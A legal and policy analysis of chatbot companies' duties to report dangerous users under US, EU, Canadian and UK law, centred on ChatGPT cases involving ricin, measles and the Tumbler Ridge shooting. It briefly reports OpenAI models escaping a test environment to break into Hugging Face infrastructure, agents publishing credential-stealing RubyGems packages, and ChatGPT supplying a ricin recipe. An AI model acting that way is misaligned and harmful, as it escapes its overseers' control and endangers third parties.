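The queries would almost certainly not have met the 2025 threshold. The revised threshold is looser on paper, since the user no longer has to name a target or a date. But reviewers must still find a potential risk of imminent violence, and a person at the start of a long biological project is not about to hurt anyone. OpenAI designed its safeguards on the assumption that biological attacks develop slowly, but it tells the police about violence only when it seems imminent.

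Bans make the mismatch worse. OpenAI learns about a user from their conversations, so the ban is often its last chance to judge how close the danger is. A slow project will usually not look imminent at that point. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after her ban. If a danger becomes imminent months after a ban, OpenAI won't know unless the user comes back and the company recognises them.

An attack can also be much closer than it appears from a conversation about materials. Five days before the explosion, the Las Vegas bomber asked ChatGPT about an explosive, suppliers along his route and phones that need no personal details. He named neither a target nor a date in the exchanges that The Star describes.

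For weapons, a better test would put less weight on timing. Reviewers could consider how much harm the weapon might do, how far the preparation seems to have gone and whether the user has shown any wish to hurt people. The practical case for the imminence test is that police can do little with a vague worry about a stranger. Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, made this point about reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable". Asking for evidence of preparation would address that concern, because an investigator can act on an attempt to buy a pathogen even if no date has been set for an attack.

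### Which users and which threats

The looser criteria are not confined to Canada, since OpenAI published the April statement as general policy. However, O'Leary promised the direct police contacts only to Canada. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations also told Mother Jones that the triggers for a referral can vary with each country's regulations. A user in Ohio and a user in Ontario might therefore write the same thing and be treated differently, though OpenAI has not explained how the variation works.

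It is less clear how OpenAI's referral rules apply to biological queries. O'Leary wrote about "cases involving violent activities", and Van Rootselaar broke the policy on violence. The April statement is broader. It lists terrorism and weapons development among the forbidden uses and refers to harm to others without limiting the kind. A bioweapon query can therefore qualify for a referral, but it must meet the same imminence test as a threat with a gun. OpenAI has announced no separate threshold for biology.

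Taken literally, OpenAI's July reply to the Journal would suggest that its threshold for referring biological queries is lower than its general one. In the coverage, the company says it refers queries that pose credible, real-world dangers and does not mention imminence. The outlets or the company probably left imminence out when summarising.

Users on corporate plans may escape review almost entirely. OpenAI had more than nine million such users by April 2026, in over a million businesses. It reserves the right to monitor their accounts for safety, but an industry source told Mother Jones that AI companies sell corporate plans by promising to look only in exceptional circumstances. The source called the plans "a total blind spot". This gap is significant for biology because people with laboratory training and equipment are more likely than most to have an account through work.

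### What the investigators mostly reported

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told the New York Times that the team then mainly informed law enforcement about child-exploitation material, which federal law requires companies to report. If he is right, most of the team's reports to the authorities were legally required, and few were optional referrals over threats of violence.

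Marple's account is useful because few people have described this work from the inside under their own names, but it predates AutoInvestigator, the revised criteria and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. He is also not neutral. He now runs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and wants the law to require chatbot companies to file suspicious activity reports, as banks do.

He also offered a reason for OpenAI's reluctance that the company has not given. A referral gives the police a transcript, which may show that the chatbot helped the user. In the ricin case, the police would see ChatGPT explaining how to make the poison. OpenAI therefore has the most to lose from reporting the users its model has helped most, though there is no evidence that this influenced any particular decision.

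Marple thinks the police, not company employees, should judge which threats are credible. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, said this requires finding out where a user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to follow through. A chatbot company can do some of this research, and Marple himself said that a long conversation reveals more than a search query. He also conceded that some alarming conversations come from novelists, fantasists and researchers testing the chatbot.

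### Referrals since the July 2026 report

OpenAI does not appear to have changed its referral threshold in response to the Journal's July report. Its next major announcement on violence came on 30 October, about five weeks after the Mother Jones article, and dealt mainly with ChatGPT's responses. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the chatbot will give less detail about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs. These measures might have made a difference in Tumbler Ridge, but they have little to do with somebody asking how to make a toxin.

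In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little more than two a day. The company had about 800 million weekly users earlier in the year, so this is roughly one referral per quarter for every four million users. Referrals are now routine, but OpenAI did not say how many concerned biology. There is also no figure for 2025, so it is impossible to tell how much difference the looser criteria made.

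*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027. The safety report would help here only if it counted biological referrals separately and compared them with the number of accounts OpenAI banned for biological queries.

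## What United States law requires and permits

OpenAI broke no known reporting duty when it suspended the users in the Journal's article without telling the police. US law lets companies report credible threats to the police but doesn't require them to. *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort's March 2026 article for a Minnesota law journal, reaches the same conclusion about online threats in general.

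Federal law requires companies to report one kind of illegal content, and it may forbid them to hand over users' conversations except in an emergency or a few other situations. California and New York have passed laws that require incident reports about AI models. Victims and families from Tumbler Ridge are also asking a court to hold OpenAI liable for staying silent.

### No general duty to report a crime

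Americans generally have no legal duty to report other people's crimes. In most states, even someone who overhears two strangers planning a murder doesn't have to call the police. A few states are stricter. Ohio makes it an offence to knowingly fail to report a felony, and Texas requires people who witness certain violent felonies to report them. Both laws concern crimes that someone has committed or is committing, so they don't readily apply to a question about how to make a poison.

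The federal offence of misprision of felony (18 U.S.C. 4) sounds broader. It applies to a person who knows of "the actual commission of a felony", conceals it and fails to tell the authorities as soon as possible. The maximum prison sentence is three years.

The wording leaves out most of what a chatbot company might learn. The felony must already have happened, so knowing about a plan isn't enough unless the planning is itself a felony. It must also be a federal felony, and murder is usually a state crime. The person must conceal the crime as well as fail to report it. Federal courts have taken concealment to mean an active step, such as lying to investigators or hiding evidence.

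Suspending an account is hardly concealment in this sense, because the company can keep the conversation and the police can still demand it. Deleting a conversation to keep it from investigators would be very different, but the coverage of the Journal's article contains no such allegation.

In the ricin case, OpenAI had a record of a request and a remark about killing family. Unless the user had already started to make or obtain the poison, they had probably not completed a federal felony that OpenAI could conceal.

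### The biological weapons offences

Whether the ricin user had committed a federal felony depends mainly on section 175 of the federal criminal code. That section makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. It also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies. Ricin is a toxin, and the section is not limited to attacks on many people.

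Asking for instructions would rarely amount to an attempt. Courts generally look for a substantial step towards the crime, and buying the raw material and equipment comes much closer to that than typing a question. The remark about killing family is also hard to treat as a threat, because the user made it to a chatbot and neither parent received it. A prosecutor might view the case differently if the user had also bought supplies, but OpenAI would probably have known only about the conversation.

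Section 175 places obligations on the person who wants the weapon. Even if the request was a felony, the section does not require a company, or anyone else, to report a violation they learn about.

Another federal offence could in theory apply to ChatGPT's answer. It covers people who pass on instructions for a weapon of mass destruction knowing that the recipient intends to use them in a violent federal crime. They must know this at the time, and probably nobody at OpenAI had read the remark when the chatbot replied. Because the offence consists of handing over the instructions, a company could not escape liability by calling the police afterwards, and a company that gave no instructions would not be liable.

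### The federal duty to report child abuse material

Companies do have to report users who share child sexual abuse material, under section 2258A of the same code. The duty begins when a provider has actual knowledge of apparent abuse material, according to *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?*, a guide for AI companies by the law firm Traverse Legal. The provider must then report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. NCMEC reviews the report and forwards it to the appropriate police force, so the company doesn't have to work out which one to contact.

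The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the fines for failing to report. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users, such as OpenAI, now faces up to $850,000 for a first failure and up to $1 million for each later one. The earlier maximums were $150,000 and $300,000. Smaller providers face somewhat lower fines. Providers must also preserve the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days.

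Van Dort stresses that the law doesn't require providers to monitor accounts or search for the material, so a company that never looks may have nothing to report. OpenAI does look, and Traverse Legal warns AI companies that inspecting prompts can give them the knowledge that triggers the duty to report. The firm sells advice on this problem, but its description of the trigger agrees with Van Dort's.

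A bioweapon query is harder to recognise than most abuse material. Possessing an abuse image is generally illegal whatever the owner plans to do with it, so a reviewer can often decide from the image alone. A question about ricin may come from a toxicologist or a poisoner, so the reviewer has to judge the asker's intent.

The contrast has become less sharp since 2024, when Congress added child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors to the crimes providers must report. Enticement often takes place in conversation, so providers already have to make some judgements from text about what an adult is trying to get a child to do. They still have more evidence than a typical bioweapon query offers, because the conversation is usually part of the crime of enticement.

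The duty to report child sexual abuse material would not have applied to the ricin request. If the same user had also uploaded an abuse image, OpenAI would have had to report the image to NCMEC, but it could still have decided whether to report the talk of murder.

### Emergency disclosure

Permission to report the ricin user comes from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that section 2702 generally bars companies that carry or store people's communications from disclosing the contents. One exception, section 2702(b)(8), allows disclosure in an emergency. Van Dort explains that the company must believe in good faith that somebody could die or be seriously hurt in the emergency, and that it needs to disclose the conversation without delay.

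Good faith is a generous standard. A company doesn't have to be right about the danger or have the kind of evidence that police would need for a warrant. It also doesn't have to identify a victim, because the endangered person can be anyone. But the exception only allows disclosure, so an employee who sincerely believes that a user is about to kill someone can legally decide not to report it.

The exception also doesn't contain the word "imminent", which has appeared in every version of OpenAI's referral threshold. Its nearest terms, "emergency" and "without delay", suggest urgency but could cover a danger with no specific date. According to Van Dort, OpenAI's policy on government data requests, in force since January 2026, uses nearly the same words as the statute. That policy therefore allows somewhat more disclosure than the company's public referral threshold does.

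OpenAI could almost certainly have reported the ricin user under this exception. If the user plainly said they intended to poison their parents, a reviewer could easily have believed in good faith that two people were in danger. One outlet described only a hint of that intention, but the hint came in the same conversation as a lethal recipe.

Emergency disclosure is harder to justify for a slow pathogen project. Someone who spends weeks asking how to make a virus spread may be more dangerous than the ricin user, but a company could struggle to explain why the police needed the conversation without delay. Emergency disclosure works best for threats that a chatbot company is least likely to miss anyway, such as a user who announces an attack.

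### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act decades before AI chatbots were widely used. The Act divides providers into electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, as email does, and remote computing services, which store or process data for customers, as cloud storage does. Pervaiz (2026) examines how these definitions apply to services that use AI and finds that they are still central to government access to data almost forty years later.

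Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, thinks that an exchange with ChatGPT can count as electronic communication even though no other person is involved. Visiting a website also means exchanging data with a computer, and courts have treated that as electronic communication for over 20 years. They have also counted search queries and text entered in online forms as "contents". A prompt looks much like either of these, and Pfefferkorn argues that the chatbot's reply is covered too. She cites the surveillance law experts Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who reached a similar view of prompts from the legislative history.

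Her other evidence comes from the government's conduct. A Homeland Security agent in Maine applied for a warrant to get data about a ChatGPT user from OpenAI, citing the Act. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, the maker of Grok. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent in Maine may have copied the wording from an old template for email warrants. The xAI warrant is sealed, so nobody outside the case knows which law it cites. Two warrants are weak evidence of federal policy, but they do show investigators taking the safer course of getting a warrant.

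Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of practising lawyers also agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both of the Act's categories. The panel discussed the question only briefly, and it was considering warrants, not companies that contact the police on their own initiative.

The best argument against coverage is that AI companies read conversations for safety and often train models on them. In July 2024 a California appeals court ruled that the Act's ban on disclosure did not protect messages on social media platforms that use their customers' content for their own business purposes. The same reasoning could apply widely to chatbots. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, objected that the ruling upset a decades-old understanding. The state's supreme court agreed to review the case,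 so companies could not safely base their policies on the appeals ruling.

In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) would rather have Congress clear up the confusion with a single rule requiring the government to get a warrant before it can make providers hand over users' content. That rule would settle what the police can demand, but it would not by itself decide what a company should volunteer.

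It is unclear whether the Act covers ChatGPT, but neither answer would create a duty to report. If it does, OpenAI needs an exception before it gives a conversation to the police, and the natural one is emergency disclosure. If it doesn't, OpenAI can report much more freely, as long as it respects its own privacy policy and other laws, and could even report users whose projects are alarming but slow. A cautious company would assume the Act applies, which probably makes it less willing to report cases that fall short of an emergency.

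The police can also request conversations, but OpenAI's policy is to hand over content only in response to a warrant or an equivalent order. This helps when investigators already suspect somebody, but they had no reason to ask about the ricin user if the chatbot conversation was the only sign of danger. They could in principle demand the names of everybody who had typed a certain question about ricin, using what Pfefferkorn calls a reverse prompt warrant. She urges companies to refuse overbroad ones. OpenAI's policy requires each demand to identify the account, so a request for every ricin query should fail.

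### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The state laws on advanced AI cover reports about incidents, not reports about users. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it to follow California's law closely. Both laws apply to developers of the most powerful models, including OpenAI.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
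|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

"Critical safety incident" sounds as though it might cover a chatbot that teaches someone to make ricin, but California's definition is narrow. It has four parts:

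- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed, and it concerns deception by a model rather than a user's question. ChatGPT gave a bad answer to the ricin request, but it did not deceive OpenAI, whose own systems could record the answer.

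The scale of harm required is another obstacle. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include expert-level help with a biological weapon, but a plan to poison two parents falls far below the threshold. The definition also excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. If Pearl is right that books remain the more dangerous source, this would exclude many of the answers in the Journal's article.

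A vaccine-resistant measles virus could easily claim more than 50 victims, but SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the requests for one unless they had led to actual harm. A near miss, in which a model gives excellent instructions to somebody who never uses them, is not a critical safety incident. A regulator would learn most from cases in which nobody has died yet, so this is a serious gap in a law meant to give early warning.

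The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering near misses. It also counted certain events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, including a major failure of a model's controls. A failure to refuse dangerous biological requests might have qualified if it had shown a large enough risk. Later amendments replaced that approach with one much closer to California's.

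Under SB 53, a developer that discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police, within 24 hours. This deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so an imminent poisoning doesn't qualify just because it is imminent. An ordinary report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services and is meant to describe the incident, which a company could usually do without naming the user.

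SB 53 could turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and California can fine them for breaking it. If OpenAI committed in its framework to referring certain biological queries to the police, the state could fine it up to $1 million for failing to refer one. OpenAI's existing promise to notify law enforcement probably doesn't have this effect, because it appears in a separate policy document, the company's April statement on community safety.

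### The companion chatbot laws

State laws on companion chatbots deal more directly with individual users. Twelve states have passed them, mainly to protect children and people in distress. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists New York, California and Hawaii as the states where they already apply. The other nine take effect in 2027.

All twelve require a protocol for detecting when a user talks about suicide or self-harm and directing that user to crisis or mental health services. Several also cover dangers such as violence to others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon add steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

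These protocols direct users to help. The laws, as Tobey and colleagues describe them, do not require a company to give a user's name to the police. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services, but those reports must leave out personal information.

It is also unclear whether every companion chatbot law covers ChatGPT. Most cover only bots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, but none of those five is in force yet. ChatGPT remembers past conversations and many people treat it as a companion, so OpenAI would be unwise to assume that ChatGPT is exempt.

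The ricin user talked about killing family members, not about suicide, so a law that covers only self-harm would not have applied to the remark. One of the broader laws might have led ChatGPT to suggest a crisis line, which could help if the user was in distress and willing to call, but nobody would have warned the parents. A researcher or novelist who asked about ricin without mentioning self-harm or violence would fall outside all twelve protocols.

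### The therapist's duty to warn

Courts can create duties that no legislature has written, as they have for therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly held Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her family sued the university.

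The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously endangers. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, writes that most states now recognise some version of this duty. Reasonable steps can include warning the victim or notifying the police. The therapist in the 1976 case had called the police, which is what OpenAI's critics say the company should have done in Tumbler Ridge.

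The ruling is an exception to the general rule that people have no duty to protect strangers from violence by others. The court based the exception on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Whether the exception extends to AI companies depends largely on whether a chatbot's relationship with its user is similar enough to a therapist's relationship with a patient.

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, finds the argument for extending therapists' duty to warn to AI companies appealing. People tell chatbots about mental health problems, failing relationships and violent thoughts, and most companies have systems that detect alarming conversations. A company that has read a threat knows something the victim doesn't and could warn somebody with little effort. Lior adds that a duty might be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because therapists owe their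 patients strict confidentiality and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, however, AI companies are also subject to a legal ban on disclosure, and a court would have to fit any duty to warn within the Act's exceptions. The exception for emergency disclosure would probably allow a duty to tell the police about an urgent threat. It gives less support to a duty to warn the victim directly, because it permits disclosure to the government, not to private individuals.

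Lior also sets out the objections. Even trained clinicians predict violence poorly, and content moderators aren't clinicians, so a broad duty could produce many false positives. A chatbot company also has hundreds of millions of users, compared with a therapist's dozens of patients. The company might cut back its monitoring so that it never learns enough to be liable. Many alarming conversations name no target, so it is unclear whom the company should warn.

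She proposes a narrow duty that would apply only after a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the conversation. Companies would not have to act on every automated flag, and the duty would have covered Tumbler Ridge, where about a dozen employees discussed the account. However, it gives companies a reason to send fewer conversations to human reviewers, the same problem Lior raises about monitoring. A court could fix that only by also requiring a reasonable amount of review, which would mean the duty was no longer narrow.

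The ricin case would fit a Tarasoff duty unusually well, because the user's parents are identifiable and OpenAI could have given the police whatever account details it held to help find them. But nobody is known to have been hurt, and negligence claims generally require an injury. If the user never acted, the parents would have little to sue over, even if the company had been careless. The measles requests would fit poorly even if somebody had followed the instructions, because the users had not identified anyone they meant to harm.

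### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge cases do involve deaths and injuries, and they may test whether an AI company has a duty to warn. Victims and families have filed dozens of claims in a federal court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. They allege that the company negligently failed to report Van Rootselaar's conversations to the police. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) describes more suits, in which the plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

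British Columbia joined them on 21 September 2026. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the province is suing for negligence and unsafe product design. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share that history.

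The product claim matters because it could succeed even if there is no duty to warn. A court might find that ChatGPT was unsafe because of what it told the shooter, without deciding whether OpenAI should have called the police. In the ricin case, that would mean the company was liable for providing the recipe but not for failing to report the user. Companies would then have a stronger reason to improve refusals than to report more users to the authorities.

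To win the negligence claim, the plaintiffs must prove causation as well as duty. They must show that a warning would probably have made a difference, and OpenAI can point out that the local police already knew Van Rootselaar. The plaintiffs can answer that the police had never seen her conversations about mass violence, and the chat logs will be important evidence for this.

No reported ruling has so far decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, and an American court may never decide that in these cases. In September the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the company's argument that the claims belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the case raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. If the court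 agrees, Canadian judges will probably take up the question, and Tarasoff, a California precedent, would not bind them.

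## What the law requires in the European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom

The coverage of the Journal's article doesn't name the countries where the suspended ChatGPT users lived, so some of them may have lived under stricter laws than those of the United States. The European Union (EU) already requires certain online services to report threats to life, though it is uncertain whether ChatGPT is one of them. Canada's parliament is considering a bill that would lead to guidelines on when chatbot companies should call the police. The United Kingdom requires people to report what they know about planned terrorism, but not about planned murders in general.

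### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online services such as social networks and marketplaces. Its Article 18 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. If a hosting service learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening a person's life or safety, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities and give them the relevant information it has. This duty also covers crimes that are likely to happen but haven't yet.

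Article 18 therefore requires services to report users, which US federal law does only for child abuse material and a few related crimes. The report goes to the EU country where the crime is likely to happen, or where the suspect or the potential victim lives. If the service can't tell which country that is, it must report to the police in the country where it has its European base or to Europol, the EU's police agency. National authorities can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA.

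The test is also broader than OpenAI's referral threshold because it covers crimes that are likely but not imminent, which would help with slow pathogen projects. But the service must suspect a crime, not just find a question disturbing, and Article 18 gives no guidance on how much suspicion is enough.

Like the US duty to report child abuse material, this duty begins only when the service becomes aware of the information, and the DSA rules out any general obligation to monitor users. A company is clearly aware of a threat once a reviewer has read it. It is less clear whether an automated flag counts as awareness. OpenAI could argue that nobody knew about a remark that only software had processed, but that would be awkward if it had suspended the user over the same conversation.

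### Whether ChatGPT is a hosting service

The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. The EU adopted the law in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so lawmakers can't have had the chatbot in mind.

ChatGPT stores users' conversations and the files they give it so that they can return to them, and it lets them publish conversations through shared links. Users also write the prompts, which are the part of a conversation most likely to reveal a planned crime.

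The argument against classing ChatGPT as a hosting service is that people use it to get answers, and storage is arguably a by-product. The model writes those answers, so they aren't information that the user provided. The argument is stronger for temporary chats, which OpenAI leaves out of the user's history but keeps for a while for safety reasons. It therefore stores these chats for its own purposes, and hardly at the user's request.

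The case for coverage seems stronger for ordinary saved conversations. The DSA can apply to one part of a service and not another, so a court could treat the saved history as hosting without deciding how to classify the model's answers. OpenAI would still have a respectable defence, and a company that reads the definition of hosting narrowly will report less.

In late 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. That status is for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce the wider risks of the service. It would not settle whether Article 18 applies, because a search engine isn't necessarily a hosting service.

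National laws can go further than the DSA. In Germany, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented commits a crime by failing to warn the authorities or the intended victim. That duty applies to individuals, such as a reviewer who reads a conversation, and it doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a hosting service. It is unclear whether German prosecutors could apply it to an employee in California.

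If the ricin user or the parents lived in the EU, Article 18 is the best argument that OpenAI had to report the case. That argument depends on ChatGPT being a hosting service and on OpenAI having noticed the remark about killing family. If both were true, OpenAI could have been required to report even in the version in which the user only hinted at murder, because a hint alongside a poison recipe is a reasonable ground for suspicion.

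### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but it does not require them to report users. Article 55 applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". These companies must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

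An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition covers far more poisonings than California's. One death is enough, whereas SB 53 is mostly about catastrophes. The word "indirectly" also makes it harder for a company to argue that the killer, not the chatbot, caused the death.

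The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, thinks the definition of "serious incident" could still miss important cases. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* traces the problem to how the EU wrote the law. The original proposal covered only AI systems built for a specific purpose. After ChatGPT's release, lawmakers added rules for the underlying models but kept the definition they had written for systems.

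LawAI's main example involves cybersecurity, not biology. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody died, and the law appears to treat "property" as physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report the incident. The company told the AI Office anyway. It did not report an incident two months earlier, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

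The Commission has partly closed this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed contains similar wording. Neither document binds companies or courts, although LawAI considers them the most authoritative reading available without a court ruling.

There is no equivalent fix for biology. LawAI wants companies to report a near miss if it shows that a model poses materially more systemic risk than before, and it wants the AI Office to confirm that biological and chemical risks count. It argues that the current text might already cover such cases if regulators read it in light of its purpose. But the company first decides whether to report, and its lawyers may well read the text more literally.

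Article 55 probably did not require OpenAI to report the ricin case, because nobody is known to have died or fallen ill. Even on LawAI's broader reading, one poison recipe might not materially increase systemic risk. The measles requests would be a stronger case for reporting if ChatGPT had given expert-level answers.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

On 10 June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, part of which deals with chatbots. The bill would set up a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot companies to reduce certain harms and publish plans explaining how they do it.

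Canada's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would apply to publicly accessible chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, including friendship or therapy. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, ChatGPT would almost certainly be covered, even if OpenAI doesn't market it as a companion. The government would set the minimum number of users by regulation and could add smaller services that pose a significant risk. The definition is limited to systems that communicate over the internet, so it would exclude a model running entirely on someone's own computer.

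The bill would require companies to reduce the risk of a chatbot giving users "harmful content". It lists seven kinds, and poison recipes are not among them. The closest is terrorism content, which includes giving people skills or expertise for a terrorist act. The bill defines terrorism as violence or property damage for a political, religious or ideological purpose. Instructions for an extremist who wants to spread a virus could therefore count, but equally good instructions for someone who wants to poison their parents probably would not. A separate rule covers chatbots that encourage killing, but ChatGPT can explain how to make ricin without encouraging anyone to use it.

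#### The crisis protocol

Section 51 of the bill, on crisis intervention, is the part closest to the ricin case. It would apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would have to stop the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service that is currently open and staffed by people.

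Section 51 doesn't require companies to tell the police. If a user ignores the crisis line and closes the window, the company has done what the section requires. Section 52 would allow later regulations to add measures for the same situations. These could perhaps include a police report, but the bill doesn't require one.

The protocol also applies only if the user expresses an intention, so someone who asks only technical questions about a pathogen wouldn't trigger it, however alarming the questions.

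#### The guidelines on calling the police

Section 17 would require the Digital Safety Commission to publish guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information it should provide and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

The word "should" makes this a recommendation. A chatbot company's duty to act responsibly is to comply with sections 49 to 57 and certain orders about access to data. Section 17 isn't part of that duty. The table compares the proposed test with other tests that might apply to a ChatGPT user.

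| Rule | What the company must believe or suspect | Must the danger be imminent? | Is a report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's threshold, April 2026 | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | No, OpenAI has only promised to report |
| US emergency disclosure | An emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Not expressly, but disclosure must be needed without delay | No |
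| EU, DSA Article 18 | A crime threatening life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely | No | Yes, for hosting services |
| Canada, Bill C-34 section 17 | A risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | No | No, guidelines would recommend it |

The Canadian test is the loosest of the four on its face. It requires only reasonable grounds to suspect a *risk*, and messages from many novelists and angry teenagers could meet that standard. The Commission would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression when writing the guidelines, so the final version may well be narrower.

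Some critics expect the bill to produce too many reports anyway. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and large fines would push companies to monitor users more and disclose more conversations to the police. The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* gives the maximum penalty as C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for offences. Failing to follow the police guidelines wouldn't by itself lead to a fine. But the criticism has some basis, because a company worried about breaking the crisis rules might report doubtful cases to be safe.

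#### What companies would have to disclose

The bill would do more for transparency. In its safety plan, each company would have to give the Commission its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, along with the number of notifications it made, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation, but would normally include the number of notifications.

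OpenAI published its quarterly referral figure voluntarily. If the bill covered their chatbots, Google, Anthropic and the others would have to publish theirs too. The bill doesn't require a separate count of biological or chemical cases, so the public might not learn how many there were, though the Commission could tell from the circumstances.

A social media company that blocks terrorist content or content inciting violence would have to preserve it for a year. The chatbot rules contain no equivalent requirement, although companies would have to keep the records needed to check their compliance. If a company suspended a user and later deleted the conversation, the police might find no record of it when they had a reason to ask.

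The bill also would not require companies to search their services for harmful content. They would still need some way to recognise a user who announces a murder, so that the chatbot could interrupt the conversation. The bill exempts private messages between people on social media from its duties, but not conversations with a chatbot.

### The bill's progress and British Columbia's demands

In February, Canada's federal ministers threatened to legislate on how OpenAI alerts the police, The Logic reported. The bill they introduced four months later leaves that decision to the companies.

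One reason may be the reaction to an earlier online harms proposal. Canadian law professor Geist (2026) recalled that critics attacked it for encouraging monitoring and rapid reports to the police, and warned against reviving the same surveillance concerns with chatbots.

After the shooting, British Columbia asked for a requirement that AI companies report violent content to the police. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but complained that it lacked this requirement, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

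The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that in September Sharma asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Parliament could do this by punishing a company for failing to report a threat or for providing a chatbot that helps somebody commit a crime, but only the first would make reporting mandatory.

Prime Minister Mark Carney neither promised nor refused to change the Criminal Code when reporters asked him about Sharma's request on 29 September. He replied that the government had been looking at the safety of social media and AI separately from her proposal, Karadeglija reported.

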